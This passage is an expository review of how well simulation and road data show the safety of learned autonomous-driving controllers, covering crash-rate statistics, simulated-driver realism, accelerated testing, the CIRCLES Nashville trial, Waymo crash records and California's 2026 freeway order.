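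Disturbances can also be much worse in combination, as in the *SIGN-MAPPO* test that put mostly aggressive drivers into heavy traffic. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Six disturbances at five strengths each give 15,625 combinations, and running 1,000 episodes of each would take more than 15 million simulated drives.

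## What a clean simulation record can show

Suppose a merging controller gets through all its simulated tests without a crash, and its developer concludes that it is reliable enough for the road. The conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

1. The developer ran enough tests to reveal a crash rate that would matter.
2. The simulated drivers behave like real ones.
3. The tests include the rare situations in which people get hurt.
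4. The metrics count every failure that matters.

Running more of the same tests helps with the first premise and does little for the others.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a controller crashes in a share p of independent runs, the probability of N clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^N$. At 95% confidence, a tester can rule out every p that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies

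$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 300 runs without a crash, the true crash rate could still be 1%. Yan and colleagues had no crashes in 1,000 exit runs, so the true rate there could be as high as 0.3%, or about one crash in 330 attempts. These figures are upper limits, calculated as 3/N for N clean runs, and the true rate may be far lower. A single crash in N runs raises the limit to about 4.7/N.

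The thousands of episodes a policy drove in training can't be added to its test record, because they belong to earlier versions of the policy, most of which drove worse. Choosing the best of several policies can also make a clean record misleading. Suppose a developer trains ten policies that each crash in 1% of runs, tests each one 300 times and publishes the best. Each policy has a 5% chance of a clean record, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one policy will have a clean record. Testing the chosen policy on a fresh set of runs solves this.

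### From trips to kilometres

Simulation studies mostly report crashes per run or per car, while official statistics on human drivers report crashes per distance driven. In the PALCAS tests, 2.45% of the CAVs crashed on a 2.4 km road when CAVs made up 60% of the traffic. If every CAV drove the full length, that is 0.0245/2.4 = 0.0102 crashed CAVs per kilometre, or about one per 100 km. Some cars joined or left partway, so the true distance per crash is probably shorter.

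*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) takes its human crash rate from a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration report on 2021. American drivers covered about 829,000 km per police-recorded crash. A University of Michigan study of ride-hail drivers gives one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

The PALCAS rate is therefore roughly 8,000 times the national rate and 250 times the San Francisco rate. The comparison is rough because police records leave out many minor bumps, the national rate counts a two-car collision once, and a short road with three on-ramps is harder to drive than an average kilometre. These differences might explain much of the gap with San Francisco, but they could hardly explain the 8,000-fold gap with the national rate.

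To show with 95% confidence that a controller crashes no more often than the average American driver, a tester needs about 2.5 million km without a crash, which is three times the 829,000 km that American drivers average per crash. On the PALCAS road, that is a little over a million trips.

Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so demonstrating a low death rate takes far more driving. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive on real roads to demonstrate their safety. The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. The 3/N rule gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night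 at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

Even then, the tester would know only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error of a count n is about 1.96/√n. At the human rate, that many deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Robotaxi operators have since built up crash records on real roads, but a controller that has driven only in simulation has no such record.

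Gigaflow, a simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, covers 7.2 million km an hour on one computer with eight graphics processors, at under $5 per million km. It would need about 20 minutes to cover the 2.5 million km and less than three days to cover the 443 million. The number of runs is therefore the easiest of the four premises to satisfy, and the value of the simulated kilometres depends on the other three.

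### How a policy learns to exploit simulated drivers

Suppose a ramp car at 25 m/s moves into the main lane 10 m ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. The driver behind has to lose 5 m/s before the gap closes. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) has no reaction time, so a simulated driver brakes at once. Human drivers take longer:

| Delay before braking | Gap left | Constant braking needed |
|---|---|---|
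| None (IDM) | 10 m | 1.25 m/s² |
| 1 s | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 2.5 m | 5 m/s² |
| 2 s | 0 m | Collision |

In training, the ramp car merges into the 10 m gap, receives its reward for arriving and never crashes. The estimated value of merging at 10 m rises with each success. Waiting for a 40 m gap takes longer, and discounting shrinks the later reward, so the policy learns to choose the short gap. Merging at 8 m also works when the policy happens to try it. A larger crash penalty would not help, because the simulated driver always brakes in time and the penalty never applies.

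Designers can vary the simulated drivers, as Valiente and colleagues did by using three temperaments, but even the aggressive drivers respond instantly and never look at a phone.

Rahmani and colleagues point out in their April 2026 survey of mixed-traffic simulation that rare late responses determine crash risk. A simulator could reproduce the average reaction time exactly and still underestimate that risk. If one driver in 100 needs two seconds, the merge in the example causes a collision about once in 100 attempts, even if the other 99 drivers react in time. The survey describes psychological models that reproduce the full spread of response times, but these mostly cover single yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to accept a gap. The common simulators still use rule-based drivers or replayed recordings.

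Simulated drivers can be learned from recordings of real traffic, but a recording shows only what drivers did around the cars that were actually there, not what the driver behind would have done if a CAV had cut in. Rahmani and colleagues call this the causality gap and consider it a limit on every method that learns from recorded driving. They suggest collecting data in which automated cars deliberately test how people respond. People may also change their habits as CAVs become common, for example by cutting in on cars that always yield, and no large dataset covers that change.

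A developer could instead make the simulated drivers worse than real ones, so that a clean record would be stronger evidence of safety. Policies trained in such traffic may learn to stand still, as Bouton and colleagues found. The developer can avoid this by using the worse drivers only for the final test.

### One policy in two kinds of traffic

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy's results depend on the surrounding traffic. They trained two policies by self-play, rewarding them only for reaching a destination without crashing or leaving the road. One of the two was also trained to stay close to a model built from 30 minutes of human driving. A third policy learned mainly by imitating 52 days of human driving. The researchers tested each policy on 10,000 unfamiliar nine-second scenes,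 once among copies of itself and once among replayed recordings of real road users.

| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recordings | Of these, the policy's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

*(The last column is a share of all runs.)*

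The self-play policy crashed almost three times as often among recorded drivers as among copies of itself. Policies trained directly against the recordings crashed more often among their copies, with at-fault collisions in 0.8% to 1.2% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% among recorded drivers. A low collision rate in the training traffic was a poor guide to the rate in other traffic.

Recorded cars cannot react, so they sometimes hit the policy's car even when it has done nothing wrong. This is unfair to the policy, but the test is still useful because the policy cannot force a recorded car to brake. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far results against recordings and IDM drivers apply on real roads.

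### Three million kilometres among copies

Gigaflow has the longest clean record of any system discussed here. One network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in its simulated towns, which together cover 1.6 billion km in a full training run. Each road user gets its own random reward weights, so some drive cautiously while others run red lights or drive against the traffic. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply without reason. The policy therefore has to cope with drivers it cannot predict.

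In the final test, a Gigaflow car travelled more than 3 million km on average before it hit something or left the road. That is over three times the distance driven per police-recorded crash in the United States. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made the traffic easier for this test. They removed the random noise from the cars' movements, put 50 vehicles on the map instead of up to 150, kept them from starting too close together, and had each car choose an action 15 times a second instead of about three. They also replaced the random traffic lights with regular ones and gave every driver settings that put safety first.

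The 3 million km therefore measure how reliably careful copies of one policy avoid one another. The same paper also tested the policy on three outside benchmarks, without further training:

| Test | Other vehicles | Collisions | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow's own traffic | Careful copies | Includes leaving the road | Over 3 million km |
| Waymax, all collisions | IDM on recorded paths | 187 in 44,097 runs | Under 24 km |
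| Waymax, avoidable and at fault | IDM on recorded paths | 5 in 44,097 runs | Under 900 km |
| nuPlan | IDM along lane centres | 15 in 1,118 runs | Under 8 km |

The distances for Waymax and nuPlan are upper limits, because the paper gives the length of each run as under 100 m. They are also not estimates of road safety, because many runs start in busy places, and in 41.7% of the Waymax collisions the car already overlapped another road user, typically a pedestrian, at the start. Replaying the recorded human drives produces collisions in 0.61% of Waymax runs, more than Gigaflow's 0.43%, so errors in the benchmark hide small differences between good drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute all 15 nuPlan collisions to faulty data or to other road users. They classified the collisions themselves but published videos of them.

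Gigaflow beat the best earlier systems on all three benchmarks, which is good evidence that its skill extends beyond its own simulated traffic. The results are weaker evidence about human traffic, because IDM also set the speeds of the other vehicles in Waymax and nuPlan. *SHRED* (2026) notes that all of Gigaflow's road users share one model of movement and one network, and differ mainly in their settings. The result may also be hard to repeat. A smaller reproduction by Sisask and colleagues reached a driving score of 30 on CARLA's standard routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

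Cars trained by self-play differ from human drivers mainly in speed. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a self-play policy without human data, and its cars were on average 13.3 m ahead of or behind the recorded driver's position but only 2.4 m to the side. The error along the road is worse in a merge, because the driver behind has to judge when the car will arrive.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and largely left out cameras and other sensors. They do not claim that their policy is ready for the road, and they write that methods for transferring policies to reality must come first.

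### Testing the rare events

The 3/N limit applies only to the kind of traffic the simulator produces. If no simulated driver falls asleep, a million clean runs contain no information about sleeping drivers. Rahmani and colleagues find a similar gap in recorded traffic, where the available datasets badly underrepresent near misses and erratic driving.

Accelerated testing makes dangerous events common and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of a situation x in ordinary traffic and Q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is

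$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash in run } i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one ordinary run in 10,000, and the controller crashes in a tenth of these cases. Its crash rate is then one in 100,000, so a tester would need 5 million ordinary runs to see about 50 crashes. If the tester makes the cut-in happen in half of all runs, 1,000 runs produce about 50 crashes. Weighting each crash by the cut-in's ordinary frequency divided by its test frequency, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again one in 100,000.

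In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues tested autonomous vehicles by using RL to train the surrounding vehicles to choose when to act dangerously. Ordinary training struggles because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. They reported that their method sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

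The correction is accurate only if P is. If the cut-in really happens once in 1,000 runs, the controller in the example is ten times as dangerous as the test shows, and no number of runs will reveal the error. The estimate also omits any event that the test traffic cannot produce.

Later work includes *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), which applies dense RL to adaptive test traffic. Rahmani and colleagues describe generators that learn from recorded traffic and steer towards dangerous but plausible situations, and a method that alternates between creating such situations and retraining the policy on them. They warn that finding failures is not the same as estimating risk. A search may find 100 crashes that are all variations of one rare event, or exploit a flaw in the simulator. Chen, Wang and colleagues provoked crash rates of up to 85%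 with trained attackers, but these rates are not weighted by how often such attacks occur, so they cannot be converted into a rate per kilometre.

Harder tests still reveal weaknesses that average results hide. When Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate of their policies with human data rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some collisions were probably unavoidable because a recorded car cut in too abruptly.

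### What the metrics leave out

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator. The most common metrics were success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score. None of these directly measures whether the car made someone else brake hard.

Combined scores cover more failures, but their rules differ. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan's score doesn't penalize running red lights and strongly rewards progress. A policy that runs red lights could therefore score well on nuPlan and badly on CARLA.

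The choice of metric can also decide which policy looks safer. When Cornelisse and colleagues tested policies among recorded drivers, adding 30 minutes of human driving data to training cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7% but raised the share of runs in which the car left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%. The share of runs that reached the destination without either failure hardly changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%.

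The policies also differ in crash severity. Among the at-fault collisions of the policy without human data, 23.3% changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. For a policy with human data, the share was 2.0%. A collision rate does not reflect this difference because it counts minor and severe collisions equally.

A developer can meet part of this objection by counting a run as clean only if the car arrives, hits nothing, stays on the road, does not stall and does not force another driver to brake harder than a set limit. The 3/N rule then applies to all these failures together. The developer has to fix the definition before the tests, because dropping a criterion after seeing the results has the same effect as publishing the best of ten policies.

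## Learned driving on public highways

Most of the evidence from real roads comes from the CIRCLES research project and from robotaxis. In November 2022, CIRCLES drove 100 cars with experimental speed controllers, some trained by RL, through rush-hour traffic near Nashville, Tennessee. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, have since driven much further, mostly on city streets. Both kinds of car differ from the simulated CAVs that merge onto and leave highways.

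| | Simulated merging CAVs | CIRCLES cars | Waymo robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What learning controls | Speed and lane changes | Speed, in some of the cars | Parts of the driving system |
| Who changes lanes | The policy | The person at the wheel | The car |
| Cooperation between cars | Often direct, by message | Target speeds from a central server | No negotiated merges with other makers' cars |
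| Backup | A shield, in some studies | A braking rule and the driver | The rest of the system, with no driver |

*Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass et al., 2025) studied lane changes in live traffic, but with assistance systems that leave a person in charge of the car.

### What cars tell one another

The simulated controllers assume that every CAV sends the same data in the same form, whoever built it. The US road-safety regulator proposed in 2017 that all new cars carry a radio for exchanging safety messages, but withdrew the proposal in 2023.

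CIRCLES, in which Nissan, General Motors and Toyota took part, shows how much work it takes to make cars from different makers act together. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, some cars gave the researchers' software all their sensor data and others only part of it. Some accepted acceleration or torque requests, while others let the software change only the cruise-control settings.

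Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that the cars exchanged data with a central server, not with each other. The server combined commercial traffic data with reports from the test cars and sent back target speeds over the mobile phone network. A car could therefore slow down for a jam that its own sensors could not yet detect.

The commercial data were about three minutes old and averaged speed across all lanes over stretches of roughly 800 m. Stop-and-go waves typically travel backwards at about 15 km/h, so in three minutes a wave moves some 750 m, almost a whole stretch. The data were accurate enough to warn of a jam, but a merging car needs the current positions of nearby vehicles to within a few metres.

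### One hundred cars near Nashville

In dense traffic, one driver's braking can make the next driver brake a little harder, until cars further back stop completely although nothing blocks the road. CIRCLES tried to weaken these waves of braking with cars that slow down early and gently and leave room to absorb the next slowdown.

The cars drove on Interstate 24 from 14 to 18 November 2022. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* describes them as 100 Nissan Rogues, while the paper on the control system describes the fleet as mixed. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the project trained more than 150 drivers, who followed two fixed routes in the morning rush hour. The cars had level 2 automation, which requires a person to supervise at all times. The controllers set only the speed, so the drivers steered and decided when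 to change lanes. *CIRCLES*, the project's report to the US Department of Energy, reports a local penetration rate of just over 2%.

Some of the controllers used RL, some followed fixed formulas, and others repeatedly calculated the best speeds for the next few seconds. One version of the RL controller chose an acceleration, and the other chose settings for the car's own adaptive cruise control.

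*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes an acceleration controller developed for this highway. Its inputs are the car's speed over the last half second, the speed of the car in front, the gap to that car, and the target speeds at the controlled car's present position and 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead. It outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s².

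The controller was trained with PPO in a one-lane simulation. The first car replayed a recorded drive from Interstate 24, the learned car followed it, and 24 cars simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) came behind. Replayed traffic suits car following much better than merging, since a driver rarely reacts to the car behind. But the 24 followers, whose fuel use the controller had to reduce, were still simulated with a formula rather than taken from recorded driving.

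The reward is a sum of four penalties:

- the average fuel use of the learned car and the 24 cars behind it
- the square of the learned car's acceleration
- a gap outside the permitted range
- the time gap to the car in front, so that the car does not save fuel by dropping far back

None of these is a penalty for a crash. The protection against collisions comes from a rule outside the policy.

### The rule that kept the cars apart

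The rule is a safety shield based on time-to-collision (TTC). Lichtlé and colleagues avoid the usual weakness of such limits, which do nothing between two cars at the same speed, by pretending that their car is faster than it is. They calculate the closing speed as

$$v_{\text{diff}} = \left[v\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)+1\right]-v_{\text{front}}$$

If the gap is shorter than six seconds at this closing speed, the shield ignores the policy and brakes at 3 m/s².

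| Own speed | Speed of car in front | Shortest gap with a plain 6 s limit | Shortest gap with the adjusted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 0 m | 30 m |
| 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 60 m | 90 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 0 m | 14 m |

This is more cautious than the PALCAS safe distance, which was about 10 m for two cars at 30 m/s, but the shield cannot brake harder than 3 m/s². If the car is following at 30 m/s with a 30 m gap and the car in front brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the front car stops in 56 m and the car behind needs 150 m, so the gap is 64 m too short. In an emergency, the car would depend on its driver or its factory emergency braking. A good safety record in such a test is therefore the combined result of the controller, the shield and the driver.

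### What the test measured

In simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, cars with learned controllers made up 4% of traffic and raised its fuel economy by more than 15% on recordings with many stop-and-go waves. The study measured fuel economy in miles per gallon, so a 15% rise means that the traffic burns about 13% less fuel over the same distance.

The effect in live traffic is much less certain. *Control of multi-agent systems*, written while the team was still analysing the data, reports preliminary evidence of a significant impact but does not quantify it. In simulation, researchers can replay the same morning with and without the learned cars, but on Interstate 24 the traffic volume, weather and accidents vary from day to day, which makes the effect harder to measure.

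A smaller effect than in simulation would not be surprising, because a 2% share, or one car in 50 with a controller, is half the share in the simulation. Vanderbilt University estimates that one such car influences up to 20 others. If so, at least half of the traffic was outside the influence of any test car.

An earlier experiment gave a clearer measurement. Twenty-two cars drove round a one-lane ring, and after about 90 seconds a wave formed in which speeds swung between 0 and 11 m/s. The wave disappeared when one car switched to automatic speed control and returned when its driver took over again. With automatic control, fuel use fell by 43%, and the number of times a car lost more than 1 m/s within a second fell by 98%. The same people drove with and without the controller, so it almost certainly caused the difference. However, the experiment could not test lane changes because the ring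 had only one lane.

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes another use of RL on Interstate 24, a system that sets the highway's variable speed limits. Drivers can ignore a speed limit, so a mistake by this system is less immediately dangerous than one by a policy that controls a car.

### How people drive around automated cars

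Other drivers may cut in front of a car that leaves a long gap. Lichtlé and colleagues tested the effect of such cut-ins using a lane-change model that they fitted to data from Interstate 24. The model predicts the probability of a cut-in from the gap and the speed of the car in front. With cut-ins, the learned cars smoothed traffic waves less, but more traffic got through because human drivers used the space. The policy had not been trained with this model, so the result is some evidence of robustness to unfamiliar behaviour.

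The model describes how people drive among other human drivers. People might behave differently if they knew that a car was automated and would always give way. The Nashville test site is well suited to testing this, because 276 cameras on tall poles film a 4.2-mile (6.8 km) stretch of highway and software reconstructs each vehicle's path. Researchers can therefore see what the drivers around an automated car did, as well as what the car recorded. Rahmani and colleagues asked for this kind of data when they described the causality gap in recorded traffic.

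Robotaxi crash reports are rougher evidence. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars in the same areas, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The rate would probably be higher if people commonly followed robotaxis dangerously closely, or if robotaxis often braked for no reason. But it counts only crashes, so it doesn't show whether people cut in more sharply without crashing.

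### The crash record of robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the study. Its cars have level 4 automation, so they drive without human supervision within a defined area. Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body.

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is difficult because US rules require companies to report even minor crashes of automated vehicles, whereas the data on human drivers come from the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of the driverless crashes and judged in which ones a reasonable person would have called the police. They divided the number of those crashes by the distance driven and compared the result with the police-recorded rate for human drivers in the same areas and years.

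Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often.

Waymo's result depends heavily on which crashes are judged serious enough to report to the police. Across all level 4 vehicles, only 22% of reported crash involvements clearly or possibly met that standard. If the same share held for Waymo's driverless cars, counting every report would multiply their rate by about 4.5, making them appear about 45% worse than human drivers instead of 68% better. That comparison would be unfair, because people do not call the police for every scraped bumper, but the large difference shows that a somewhat stricter or looser reading of the crash descriptions would change the result noticeably.

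Human drivers don't report every crash that they should, so the police data probably understate the human crash rate and the study understates Waymo's advantage. But the companies write the descriptions that the researchers read, and a vague description could make a crash sound less serious than it was, which would lead the study to overstate the advantage. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading each description by hand will not be practical as the fleets grow.

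The result applies only to the driverless cars in the study. It covers the complete system, including sensors, maps and the choice of where to operate, so it does not measure how much the learned components contributed. It also provides little evidence about highway merging, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and most of the distance compared was probably on ordinary streets. The 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes may not hold for deaths, which are too rare to estimate without far more driving.

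### California's freeway order

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both carrying passengers and driverless testing, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports.

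Walford (2026), in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, traces the problem back to the spring:

- In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction areas six times.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped its freeway service that month.
- On 17 June, Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 driving systems. It updated the software and resumed freeway rides in late July.
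- On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.
- On 6 November, a car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic on Interstate 280. A patrol car moved into its path, and the Waymo car changed lanes and slowed down.

Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV based its decision on the repeated entries into places with workers and equipment, and said the restriction would last until Waymo showed it had corrected the problems. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), the company had offered freeway driving in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

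According to the recall filing, some cars in the May incidents did not recognise the construction zone, and others prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first problem does not arise in simulation, because the simulator gives the policies exact data about the road. The second resembles a reward in which another goal can outweigh staying out of a closed lane. A shield that forbids closed lanes could prevent the second problem, but only if the car had recognised the closure.

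The incidents also show that a fleet's drives are not independent tests. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May, and three did so on one day in November. Cars with the same software are likely to react alike to the same cones, so a thousand of them passing one roadworks site safely is closer to one successful test than to a thousand.

The July update did not completely solve the problem. At the current volume Walford gives, more than half a million trips a week, Waymo would have made about seven million trips between the restart and 5 November, though only some of them used freeways. The cars may well have passed many closures correctly in that time. A company that tests its repair only against the closures that caused the recall could easily miss the next variation.

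### Real failures and simulated ones

The simulated tests count collisions, missed exits and stalls. The crashes in the insurance study clearly count as collisions, but the events behind the California order fit none of the three categories.

| Real event | Closest simulated failure | What the merging simulations lack |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi hits another vehicle | Collision | Nothing essential |
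| Cars pass ramp-closure signs | Taking the wrong exit | Ramps that close |
| Cars drive between cones into closed lanes | Leaving the road | Cones, workers and equipment |
| Car tries to pass a police traffic break | None, because the car failed to wait | Police vehicles and their signals |

A simulated run could count as clean even if the car drove through a construction zone, provided it hit no one, did not stall and did not force anyone to brake. Ruling out such runs would require another condition, such as staying out of closed lanes.

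The simulated policy would also need different inputs. None of the 29 numbers that Yan and colleagues give it indicates that a lane is closed, so it could not distinguish an open lane with no traffic from one closed off by cones. More training would not help, because its inputs would be the same in both cases.

Public crash data can show that robotaxis crash less than people do, but not how often they fail to complete a merge. If a robotaxi misses its exit and takes the next one, no crash report mentions it. A robotaxi that waits too long on a ramp appears in the data only if someone hits it, and if the drivers behind it collide with each other, the report may not mention the robotaxi. This may change in California, where the DMV's new rules of 28 April gave the agency a larger role in collecting data on automated driving, along with new enforcement tools, according to a background paper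 by the California State Assembly (2026).
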